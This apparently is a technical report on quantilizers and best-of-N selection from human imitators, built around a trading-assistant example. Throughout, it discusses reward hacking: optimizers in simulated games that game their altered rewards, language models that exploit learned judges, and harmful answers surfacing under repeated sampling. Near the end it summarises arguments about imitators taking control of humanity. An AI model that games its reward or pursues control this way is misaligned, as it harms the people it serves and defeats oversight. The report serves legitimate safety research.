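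The first factor of 100 in selection raises the average score by 2.67 standard deviations. The next factor of 100 adds only 1.29 and makes the safety test 100 times longer. Designers who accept mild selection therefore give up less than the selection factors suggest, unless a few proposals score far higher than they would under a bell curve.

In many tasks, a proposal either works or doesn't. Suppose a fraction s of M's proposals succeed and U ranks them above all others. The quantilizer then succeeds with probability s/q if s is less than q, and always otherwise, by the same arithmetic that gives e/q for errors. If M succeeds 1 time in 20, selection at q = 1/100 makes success certain. But if successes are as rare as correct grids were in the Sudoku example, the quantilizer still fails almost every time.

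To be both useful and safe, q must therefore be much larger than e but not much larger than s. For a success rate of 50% and at most 1% harm, M must propose successes at least 50 times as often as it proposes harmful actions that score well. If the two are equally common and score equally well, changing q doesn't help, because it multiplies the probability of each by the same factor.

One forum commenter thinks a quantilizer might therefore be fine for stacking blocks but not for curing cancer, which humans are very unlikely to do. The objection is weaker if the imitator can break a hard problem into steps that people often get right, though that means selecting more than once.

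Repeated sampling does help in practice. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 experiments by Brown and others as evidence that drawing many answers can significantly improve a language model's results. In this report's terms, s is often high enough that a modest N finds a good answer, and a smaller N should be enough as models improve.

But repeated sampling also produces harmful answers. Angell and colleagues gave several chat models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when sampled once per request, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. If the score favoured harmful answers, best-of-10,000 would return one for every request that had produced any.

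### When more samples make the result worse

As a quantilizer draws more samples, the winner's score keeps rising, but its true quality can improve at first and then decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes this as overoptimization, which Gao and others studied in learned scores.

Huang and colleagues worked out how this happens in best-of-N. Suppose true quality and U both run from 0 to 1. Let ε² be the average squared error in U over the model's answers, and let K measure how much rarer good answers are under the model than under some better policy. Leaving out constant factors, the amount by which best-of-N falls short of the better policy is at most

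K × ln(1/ε)/N + √(N × ε²).

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain an answer with an inflated score. If a typical error is 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 10,000, where the bound no longer guarantees anything. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the actual shortfall grows at about this rate. When they tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased.

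The formula also implies that a better score increases the best N only to a limited extent. If U becomes ten times more accurate, the best N grows by a factor of about 4.6, or slightly more.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) suggests that the scores are inflated because a larger N selects less typical answers, which lie outside the scoring model's training data and score well for spurious reasons. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models that control robots. It also tests drawing from 75 candidates with probabilities that rise with the score, instead of always taking the best. This helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every kind of scoring error.

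A flawed score doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Quality can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses the statistics of extreme values to work out when best-of-N keeps improving.

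These studies test errors in the score, not in an imitator. They take the base model as given and measure whether high-scoring answers are really good. None compares the base model with the humans it imitates, so the results don't show how common inhuman proposals are or how N affects their share. Quality could rise and then fall even with a perfect imitator if the score were bad.

The arithmetic does carry over. Suppose U is exactly right about most of M's proposals but gives the top score to a fraction e that are worthless. The average squared error is then e, and the second term in the formula reaches 1 when N = 1/e, the threshold at which e equals q. For smaller N, the formula gives a looser limit on the loss than e/q does. At N = 100 and e = 1/10,000, the formula's limit is about 0.1, while e/q is 0.01.

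The research also supports an advantage of quantilizers over best-of-N. In best-of-N, drawing more samples always means selecting harder. A quantilizer can use a million samples to locate the top 1% more precisely and still have a selection factor of 100. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant of best-of-N that penalizes a policy for making answers more than a set number of times likelier than the base model does. If the penalty is strong enough to prevent this entirely, the highest-scoring policy is a quantilizer, by Taylor's optimality result. Sriraman and Block prove that the variant's performance doesn't decay as the number of samples grows.

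However, they measure performance by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer is truly better than a random answer from the base model. Win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. An assistant that beat M's ordinary orders 99 times in 100 and wrecked the market the other time would have a win rate of 99%.

### Selecting at every step

The selection factors of separate choices multiply, so an assistant that selects at each of T steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to (1/q)^T times as likely as it was under M. With q = 1/100, ten steps give a factor of 10^20, which is too large for designers to offset by testing M.

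This factor matters only for harm that needs a sequence of actions. If each harmful order does its damage alone, the chance of at least one over T steps is at most T × e/q, which grows in proportion to T. Suppose instead that a scheme takes ten particular orders in a row, and M proposes each one 1 time in 100. M would propose the whole scheme only once in 10^20 attempts, but the assistant would carry it out every time if each order is the highest-scoring one at its step.

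Designers could keep the overall factor at 100 by selecting very weakly at each step. Over 100 steps, that means discarding only the worst 4.5% of proposals each time, and over 1,000 steps only the worst 0.5%. Selecting among whole runs improves the score more under the same limit. If step scores are independent, follow a bell curve and add up, choosing from the top 1% of 100-step runs raises the total by 2.67 of its standard deviations, compared with about 1 for the weak selection at each step. Choosing from the top 1% at every step raises it by 27 standard deviations, but with a worst-case factor of 10^200, so most of the gain from repeated selection comes from exceeding the limit.

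A forum commenter thinks that quantilization is safe when it produces a slightly "lucky" human imitation, but that selecting too strongly would produce an unaligned intelligence that acts by picking human-like behaviours that serve its purposes. The commenter added that if designers apply selection repeatedly, even fairly mild selection might be too strong. The commenter also credits Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, with pointing out that her own proposal avoids the problem of repetition because it relies on the human's estimates of how well things will turn out.

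Kosoy had explained this in a separate discussion, where a commenter worried that an AI that evaluates actions better than people do would rank each small step by how well it led to some distant goal, and would probably reach it. Kosoy answered that this misread her proposal. The AI selects actions for one short stage at a time and ranks the options by how the user would evaluate the situation at the end of that stage, rather than choosing a distant goal and looking for human-like steps towards it. In chess, it would look for a few moves that lead to a position the user considers good but would need luck to reach alone. Repeating this should produce play much better than the user's, though weaker than that of a program that simply tries to win.

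The commenter accepted that this removes the long-range steering, but noted that it relies heavily on the user's evaluations. The answer does seem to deal with the ten-order scheme, because if the user sees no value in the position after the third order, that order gets no advantage from where the tenth would lead. But a stage could still end in a position that the user wrongly considers good. The commenter suspected that this would be common in chess, where computers are so much stronger than people that people may misjudge many of the best moves.

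Kosoy's limit on that risk has the same form as e/q. If the user's own behaviour would corrupt the evaluation with some probability, selection raises that probability by at most a factor of 1/q. But her base distribution is the user's actual policy, and an AI that has to learn this policy reintroduces the imitator's errors. Suppose M proposes misleading manoeuvres 1 time in 10,000 and q = 1/100. Each stage then misleads the user up to 1% of the time, and over 100 stages the chance of at least one such failure could be 63%. To bring the total down to 1%, e would have to be about 1 in a million, and showing this would take about 3 million harmless samples. Those samples would also have to come from the positions that an assisted user reaches, which after a dozen lucky stages may be unlike any in the records of people working alone.

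## Choosing among human actions first and imitating afterwards

The designers of the trading assistant described so far train M on the traders' records and then select from M's proposals. They could instead rank the traders' real orders by U, keep the best, and train a model to imitate only those.

Suppose a firm has records of 100,000 orders, none of which wrecked a market. If the firm trains M first, M may still propose wrecking orders 1 time in 500, and selection at q = 1/100 can raise that to 20%. If the firm instead ranks the recorded orders before training M, it keeps the best 1,000. This ranking can't select a wrecking order, however profitable one would have been, because the records don't contain any.

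The model that learns from those 1,000 orders will make mistakes of its own, and some may wreck a market. But the assistant places whatever order the model produces, so a high score doesn't make a mistake more likely to be placed. If this model also produces an order that wrecks the market 1 time in 500, the assistant will do so 1 time in 500 instead of 1 time in 5.

### How much ranking first helps

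A new derivation, using total variation distance, shows what the firm gains. As before, let v be the distance between M and H, and let D be the most that one order can cost. Training first gives an expected hidden cost of at most

C(H)/q + v × D/q.

If the firm ranks first, let w be the distance between the final model and the top fraction of H. The limit is then

C(H)/q + w × D.

The first term is the same in both, so ranking first doesn't protect against harm that the traders really do. If one of the 100,000 orders had been very profitable but disastrous, it would be one of the 1,000 selected. But a person can read 1,000 orders and look up how the market reacted to each, so the firm has a good chance of finding and deleting it.

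Ranking first removes the division by q from the second term, but w will usually be larger than v because the final model learns from only a hundredth of the data. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, w is 10 times v, and ranking first cuts this term to a tenth. If error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, w is 100 times v, and the firm gains nothing in the worst case.

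Ranking human actions before imitating them also means that U no longer filters out M's clumsy proposals. Ranking first therefore helps most when M's errors are harmful actions that score highly on U.

### Imitating the best is still a mild form of optimization

Qin and Springenberg (2025) explain in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that imitating filtered data maximizes a lower bound on expected reward when each attempt either succeeds or fails. If training multiplies the probability of a successful action by x, expected reward rises in proportion to x, while the imitation objective rises with 1 + ln x, which is never larger than x and is only about 5.6 when x is 100. Imitation therefore gains much less than reinforcement learning from making an action far more likely, and gains nothing if the action is missing from the data. They also propose a reweighted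 version that performs better and behaves more like reinforcement learning, so it presumably does less to limit such large increases in probability.

The most profitable orders look like the work of someone who cares only about profit, so a learner that sees only those orders may give more weight to that hypothesis. The records are still evidence against a trader who always maximizes profit, since nobody in them wrecked a market even when that would have been most profitable. But they can't rule out a trader who starts maximizing profit after the next unprecedented event. The probability of 2^−L from the theorem of Cohen and colleagues therefore remains, and L may even be smaller. Ranking the orders before imitating them only prevents a later selection step from multiplying that probability by 1/q.

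### Carey's three games

Carey tested this approach in 2019 on three standard simulated tasks, each with an altered reward:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line on the right-hand hill as quickly as possible. The altered reward was how far right the car was at each moment.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay upright and move forward. The altered reward was its average forward lean, which went with good performance among human players.
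- In Video Pinball, the reward was the ordinary game score. The true aim subtracted a penalty for time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, a trick that can continue indefinitely.

Carey trained an optimizer on each reward by trial and error, and it gamed all three. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

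To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked recorded human runs by the altered reward and trained networks to copy the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%. A plain imitator copied all the runs. The results cover five random seeds.

| Task | Human runs | Runs left at q = 0.01 | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | about 9 | somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | about 38 | much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
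| Video Pinball | 380 | about 4 | somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the optimizers on all three tasks. But plain imitation did even better in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, so the quantilizers' advantage there came from the human demonstrations rather than the selection. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but in the detailed results it outperforms imitation only in Hopper.

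Carey notes two departures from the theory, working from samples and only approximating the top fraction. Both tend to matter more as q shrinks. In Video Pinball, where about four runs remained at q = 0.01, stricter selection didn't reliably raise even the altered reward. Strict selection helped only in Hopper, which had the most runs. This suggests that the other two tasks had too little data, though three tasks are too few to be sure.

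The Hopper result is also an imperfect test of the theory. Human players could push each joint forward, backward or not at all. The network predicted the probability of each choice, and the robot applied the average push, weighted by those probabilities. If half the players pushed a joint forward and half pushed it backward, the robot wouldn't push it at all, even though no player had made that choice.

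### Ranking single decisions

Carey ranked whole runs of the same game, but a trading firm's records usually hold only one order for each market situation. Ranking all the orders together would favour those placed on easy days over those that were good decisions, because a mediocre order in a boom may earn more than an excellent one in a slump.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, compare each recorded action with alternatives in the same situation. Their method has four steps:

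1. Learn from the records to estimate how well any action in any situation will turn out.
2. Train an imitator on all the records, draw about 100 actions from it in each situation, and find the estimate that marks off the top fraction.
3. Keep a recorded action only if its own estimate is above that mark.
4. Train the final policy to imitate the actions that remain.

If the mark is at the 90th percentile, the policy in step 4 has the same target distribution as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The imitator in step 2 only sets the mark. If it assigns too much probability to profitable wrecks, the mark rises and some good orders are excluded, but no wrecking orders are added. Brandfonbrener and colleagues count this as a safety benefit when the recorded behaviour is safe and unfamiliar actions may not be. They say that methods that search for the highest-valued action among those an imitator rates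 as likely enough are more prone to choosing actions outside the data.

Under the guarantee, an average squared error of ε in the value estimates can still cause a loss proportional to √(ε/q). At q = 1/100, that is ten times the loss without selection (q = 1).

In a small artificial problem, stricter filtering brought the policy closer to the best actions but made the results more variable, so the best cutoff depended on the amount of data. On recorded data from simulated robots, filtering raised the score in a simple maze from 60.3 with plain imitation to 91.0, but scores in the largest mazes stayed below 2. Updating the value estimates as the policy improved, while still imitating only recorded actions, raised the score in one medium maze from 13.3 to 60.0. None of these tasks had a hidden cost, so the results provide little evidence about safety.

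### Recent work on filtered human data

Filtering demonstrations often improves robots that learn from people of mixed skill. In *RoboDrop*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept only demonstrations whose effect on training agreed with that of a small trusted set. The average success rate on real robots rose from 35.0% to 67.5%. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) dropped the jerkiest demonstrations, which also produced more successful policies, including when older adults at a retirement facility taught a robot arm to open a microwave.

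How much data designers can discard without hurting performance varies widely. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *CUPID* that about 15% of the demonstrations were enough on one task, while on another, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports that removing demonstrations with suspect instructions raised average success from 73.8% to 78.8%, while keeping them and correcting the instructions raised it to 90.0%.

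Selecting with a bad score can also keep the wrong human actions. In one experiment by Agia and colleagues, demonstrators slid a recycling bin into place in two thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up in the rest. After the researchers changed how the bin's weight was distributed, a robot trained on all the data kept sliding it and failed every time. Filtering for consistent demonstrations didn't fix this. Ranking demonstrations by their effect on the robot's success raised its success rate to between 84% and 88%, but required 25 trial runs on the real robot. For a trading assistant, such trial runs would mean letting an untested model trade.

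Text filters have a similar weakness. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that reformatting a document to look like a Wikipedia article can get it past a quality filter that would otherwise reject it. If traders knew which orders the firm would copy, they might learn to make bad orders look like those.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that quality filters improve language models largely by removing bad text, not by making the remaining text resemble the best examples. If the same is true of trading records, the firm might get much of the benefit by dropping only the worst tenth. Training on the rest would produce a more reliable trader, but still an ordinary one.

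### The price of strict selection

Exceptional performance requires far more records. To keep the best 1 in 10,000 orders and still have 1,000 to learn from, the firm needs 10 million records. With only 10,000, it would train on a single order, and there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 belongs to the true top 1 in 10,000. An imitator trained on all the records can produce 10,000 proposals for the current situation, which is why designers want to train first and select among its proposals afterwards.

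Good demonstrations also don't help if the model can't copy them. In the Sudoku example, designers who rank the human grids before training the imitator have plenty of correct ones, but an imitator that makes as many mistakes as before will still almost never complete a grid correctly.

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) finds that filtered imitation has another disadvantage in long tasks, because the guaranteed limit on its loss grows in proportion to the task's length. With reinforcement learning on the same records, the limit can sometimes grow only with the square root of the length. Filtered imitation also does badly when the people in the records rarely take the best actions.

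### When the model supplies its own training data

Designers who run short of human records may be tempted to rank the model's own outputs and train on the best of them. In *Llama 2* (2023), for example, the developers drew several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest learned reward, trained the model on those answers, and repeated the process over several versions.

Training the next model on the first model's highest-scoring outputs brings back selection for the model's errors, even if the first round used only human data. Suppose the first model proposes wrecking orders 1 time in 500, and they score highest. If the firm trains the next model on the top 1% of these outputs, 20% of the new training data will be wrecking orders. If it repeats the process with the new model, all of the training data will be wrecking orders.

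In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues analyse a gentler version. In each round, someone picks one of K samples, usually one with a high score, and the next model learns to produce samples like the chosen ones. One round can make a sample at most K times as likely, but with K = 4, ten rounds can make it about a million times as likely. They prove that a model trained only on its own selected outputs converges to the highest-scoring part of the original model's distribution, as long as that part had some probability. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the analysis to people whose preferences differ.

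Ferbach and colleagues also tried this on an image generator. When a classifier scored images by how likely they were to show an airplane, the generator produced almost only images of airplanes within ten rounds. When the score was the classifier's confidence, whatever the image showed, some kinds of image still crowded out others.

Mixing in real data limits the drift. With K = 4 and one selected output for every five real examples, the KL divergence from the real data stays below 0.92 nats under their theorem, however many rounds follow. Their update rule also implies that no output becomes more than 2.5 times as likely as it is in the real data. Both limits assume each model learns its training data perfectly. If each round of training instead adds a 1 in 500 chance of a wrecking order, the total still stays below 3 in 500 under the same rule.

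These limits hold only if the training data contains more than K − 1 real examples for every selected output. At K = 4, more than three quarters of the data must be real. At K = 100, which corresponds to the assistant's usual selection factor, more than 99% must be real, so the model's own outputs would do little to relieve a shortage of human records.

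## The reply that the fair comparison is with optimizers that have no anchor

Jermyn concluded in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a quantilizer has little advantage over the language model it samples, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A commenter agreed but thought this was the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't sample from a model of human behaviour at all. On this view, the trading assistant should be compared with a program that searches all possible orders for the highest expected profit and has no anchor, meaning no rule that keeps it close to a base distribution.

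The commenter set two conditions: the training distribution must be safe, and the task must not need much filtering. The commenter also thought unsafe training data was a bigger problem than selection, so even they seem to doubt that general language models meet the first condition.

The missing third condition is that the exploitable error mass e must be well below q. A safe training distribution makes C(H) small, but the assistant samples from M rather than H, so if e is not well below q, the quantilizer may wreck the market as often as a maximizer does.

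The condition about filtering is harder to meet than it looks if the imitator is a language model. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey points out that a model such as GPT-3 can count as a quantilizer, with q equal to the likelihood that a human would write the prompt. That q is tiny, so the guarantee is very weak. Suppose 1 document in a million opens with a request for a trading strategy, and 1 in 100 million opens that way and goes on to give a ruinous one. The documents as a whole are very safe, but 1% of the answers to that prompt are ruinous, so selecting the top 1% of answers could return only ruinous ones. The designers therefore need a safety record for people in the assistant's situation rather than for human writing in general.

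Researchers have built many systems that select from a learned imitator, and some have compared them with optimizers that have no such anchor.

### Diplomacy, chess and Go

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all move at once, and they need each other's help to do well. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they cooperate only through their moves. In the scoring system that most of these experiments used, an average player gets one seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

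*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy by playing against itself, without any human data. It became superhuman at a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player game, one DORA playing against six programs based on human data did no better than average, while one program based on human data lost badly against six DORAs. DORA had apparently settled on conventions very different from human ones.

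*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested a search for good moves that was kept close to a human imitator, first in chess and Go, where imitators play worse than the strong players they copy. An imitator of chess players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted those players' moves 53.2% of the time. Adding a search anchored to the imitator raised this to 54.3%, and in Go a similar search raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the search also won more than 90% of games against the imitator alone. When the anchor was too weak, accuracy fell below the imitator's, to 52.4% in chess and 57.1% in Go.

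So selection can correct an imitator's errors as well as exploit them. Strong chess players try to win, and the search also scores moves by whether they lead to a win. The imitator's mistakes are mostly blunders that score badly, so a moderate search removes them. Selection works less well for the trading assistant because its traders care about things that U omits.

Jacob and colleagues developed a method called piKL for Diplomacy. The imitator suggests up to 30 likely moves for each player, and the program searches among them for a strong strategy, with a penalty of λ times the strategy's KL divergence from the imitator. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as high. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% better than search without the penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human moves.

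Search without the penalty still chooses only among the imitator's 30 suggestions, so it is closer to best-of-30 than to the unanchored optimizer the commenter had in mind. In a mixed pool of eight programs, it averaged 31.3% of the points, compared with 32.9% with the penalty and 7.9% for the imitator alone. The standard errors are 0.7 percentage points or less, so most of the gain came from searching among human-like moves, and the penalty added little.

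In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of anchor while training a program, Diplodocus, by self-play. They entered two versions of it in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six humans, who did not know which player was the program. Four programs, including the two versions of Diplodocus, played 50 games each. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested the programs against a mixed pool of other programs.

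| Program | Use of human data | Average score among humans | Average score in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play anchored to a human imitator | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker anchor | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | Training to beat a human imitator, with no anchor on its own moves | 23% | 18% |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 points among humans and 1 point in the pool. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the tournament alone doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best humans. But the gap between either Diplodocus and DORA is more than 2.5 times its standard error. Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three chose a Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

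BRBot is the most instructive of the four because it maximizes its score against a flawed model of people. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute part of Diplodocus's success to less overfitting of this kind. The imitator sometimes plays very bad moves that a human would be less likely to play, and a program that learns to punish those moves gains less from the habit against real people. BRBot still did better than DORA, by 10 points among humans and 5 in the pool. Critics of quantilizers can point out that exploiting the imitator's errors was costly, and defenders that a flawed human model was still better than none. (The imitator in BRBot's training stood in for its opponents, though, whereas a quantilizer's imitator proposes its own actions.)

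Another program, DNVI, began as a human imitator and then trained by self-play without an anchor. It scored 15% in the pool. Its play moved away from human play as training went on, so starting from human data isn't enough to keep a program close to human play.

These games don't test the main safety claim, because the programs' score was exactly what their designers wanted, with no hidden harm. Human data helped because the other players were human or resembled humans, and DORA did very well without it in the two-player game. Diplodocus used human data largely to predict other players. It was barely anchored when choosing its own moves, with a λ of only 0.0001 after the first turn. DORA's failure is also almost the opposite of the worry about an unanchored trader, whose market-wrecking order is dangerous because it succeeds in making money.

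### Robots that choose among an imitator's proposals

Robot control is a closer match to a quantilizer. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. It usually learns a value function, Q, whose estimates are least reliable for actions unlike those in the records, so a program that maximizes Q tends to pick actions whose value is overestimated.

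*EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) avoids much of this by training an imitator of the recorded behaviour, drawing N actions from it, and taking the one with the highest Q, which is best-of-N applied at every step. The paper tests this method on *D4RL* (Fu, 2020), a set of benchmark tasks with records from hand-designed controllers, human demonstrators and mixtures of policies. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

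| Task | Plain imitation | Best-of-N | Best N tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, complete | 27.2 | 36.9 | 64 |
| Kitchen, partial | 46.2 | 74.6 | 8 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 52.5 | 70.8 | 8 |
| Small maze | 59.0 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Small maze, varied data | 58.8 | 94.0 | 50 |
| Four larger mazes | 0.0 to 0.7 | 0.0 | none |

Ghasemipour and colleagues report the best N for each task, which somewhat overstates how well the method works. Even so, mild selection was often enough. In one simulated running task, where the records came from a program acting at random, choosing the best of five random actions at each step raised the total reward from 0 to 2,000.

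In most of the running tasks, a larger N improved performance. On records that mixed a half-trained program with a fully trained one, performance tended to fall as N grew. Ghasemipour and colleagues explain that a large N makes the imitator more likely to propose an action outside the data whose estimated value is wrong, so the mechanism the critics describe also occurs in a working system.

They also replaced their imitator with a variational autoencoder, which earlier methods commonly used. Without selection, the two imitators performed almost identically. When best-of-N selected from the variational autoencoder, performance was much lower than with the original imitator, in most cases worse than an earlier method's published results, and it never rose steadily with N. A designer who tested the imitators only without selection would have missed this difference. The result is some of the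 best evidence for the charge against quantilizers, because the errors that caused the damage hardly mattered until selection began.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, as its imitator. Its method, SfBC, draws candidates from the imitator and picks one with a probability that rises exponentially with Q. SfBC scored 81.3 and 82.0 on the two medium-sized mazes where EMaQ scored zero. Some of the improvement came from learning Q differently, but in most tests that changed only the imitator, the diffusion model clearly beat two simpler ones.

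One of their tests shows how an imitator can produce an action that nobody took. A car starts midway between two goals, and the records contain about as many trips left as right. Methods that can represent only a single preferred action averaged the two directions and tended to leave the car where it was. Averaging had a similar effect on Carey's robot in Hopper. SfBC reached a goal every time, while the other methods scored between 0 and 88.

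*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examined published results on some of the same tasks for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard optimizer with no anchor, meaning no penalty for leaving the data. SAC beat random behaviour only where the data covered a wide range of situations and actions. When programs could try actions and learn from the results, Ghasemipour and colleagues found best-of-N merely competitive with SAC.

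An anchor therefore helps most when the score is unreliable away from the data and practice can't correct it. That supports the commenter's reply, but the unanchored robots failed through incompetence. An unanchored trader with plenty of practice would get better at estimating profit but would still ignore every harm that U omits. The robot experiments involved no such harm, so they can't show how much an anchor reduces it.

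The method remains in use. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) applies best-of-N to short sequences of actions, partly because this limits the KL divergence from the imitator. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) includes a version with N = 16, in which the imitator is trained only to match the data and all the improvement comes from selecting by Q. A standard formula bounds the divergence of each choice from the imitator at ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.84 nats for N = 16. That is small for one choice, but over 100 choices the worst-case selection factor is 16^100, or about 10^120.

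### Language models with and without a penalty

Developers often train language models on a learned reward, which stands in for people's judgments of the answers. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they typically add a weighted KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, to keep the model from exploiting the reward's errors. The reference is often a version of the model trained on demonstrations. If this anchor works as intended, a model with the penalty should exploit those errors less than a model without it.

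Developers disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. Gradient regularization favours solutions that small changes to the model's parameters barely affect. In the paper's experiments, on both human preferences and mathematics, it did better than training either with or without the penalty.

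*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) measured the penalty's effect on reward hacking. The experiment trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to score highly with a judge based on Qwen3-14B, using either no penalty or a weight of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. A stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, assessed the real quality of the answers. By its assessment, all five resulting models exploited the training judge to a similar degree. The paper cites a 2023 study by Gao and others that also found no measurable improvement from the penalty.

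This counts against the claim that any anchor is better than none. It is less relevant to quantilizers, because a penalty discourages divergence without capping it. At a weight of 0.1, each extra point of reward offsets the penalty for 10 nats of divergence, and at 0.001 it offsets the penalty for 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 can never diverge by more than 4.6 nats, however much reward it would gain. If a successful trick was worth about a point on the training judge's scale, even the strongest penalty tested was a looser constraint than mild quantilization.

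In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a stronger penalty reduced cheating mainly by stopping the model from learning. Some developers avoid this with reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current one. But each reset moves the anchor, so after ten resets the model may be close to its latest reference and very far from the human demonstrations.

A language model without the penalty also isn't quite the unanchored optimizer of the commenter's reply, because it begins as a model of human text and its early answers come from that model. DNVI drifted from a similar start, and reward training can also move a language model a long way. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used the learned reward alone, the reward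 kept rising but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Patterns that raised the reward spread to most answers and even to the model's reasoning, which the reward didn't score.

Their remedy was to correct the score. From time to time, another language model reads the answers, looks for bad habits the reward seems to encourage, and writes penalties for them. This allowed longer training and gave better final results. For the trading assistant, it would mean adding penalties for newly discovered harms to U. That works only for harms that show up in the answers and the reviewing model can detect, so it might miss a rare order that sets off selling at other firms.

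Another kind of anchor keeps a model's training close to that of trusted runs. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main direction of a model's parameter updates changed much more in runs where the model exploited its reward than in clean runs. When they restricted updates to the directions found in clean runs, the model began exploiting its reward later and kept more of its mathematical ability. The delay helps developers who stop training early, but it doesn't set a limit on harm.

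### The alternatives include the imitator itself

The commenter's reply assumes that designers who don't build a quantilizer will build a maximizer. They might instead run the imitator M without selection, or run no system at all. If M alone wrecks the market 1 time in 500, adding selection could make wrecks 100 times as common, which would harm the public even though a maximizer would have been worse.

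How much the reply is worth therefore depends on what the designers would otherwise do. Suppose that without a quantilizer they would run a maximizer with probability m, and M without selection the rest of the time. Assume the worst, that the maximizer always wrecks the market and that all of M's wrecking orders score highest. The quantilizer then reduces expected harm if

m + (1 − m) × e > e/q.

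At q = 1/100 and e = 1/100,000, this holds whenever m is above about 0.1%, so even a small chance of preventing a maximizer would justify the quantilizer, at least if avoiding harm is all that matters. If e is 1/500, m must be above about 20%. Once e reaches q, no value of m makes the quantilizer safer. These results barely change if the alternative to the maximizer is to run nothing, because M's own harm is small next to the harm that selection may add.

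A firm deciding for itself can choose not to run a maximizer, which makes m zero. The reply is stronger in a race, where a firm that refuses to select at all may lose its customers to a less careful rival. Even then, the quantilizer has to be good enough to win those customers.

### Why plain imitation is unlikely to be catastrophic

The case for leaving the imitator alone is stronger if imitation is itself safe. Cohen and Hutter begin by arguing that an advanced imitator probably won't take control of humanity and then let it die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and advanced imitators will probably imitate humans well.

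Cohen and Hutter then reply to six arguments for the opposite conclusion. Several depend on a part of the imitator acquiring a goal of its own. For example, a good predictor has to decide what to think about, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2008 that the part making those decisions might seek control over humanity to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would never have seen its choices affect anything outside the calculation. The simplest model of its situation would therefore cover only the calculation, and it would have no reason to plan for the world outside.

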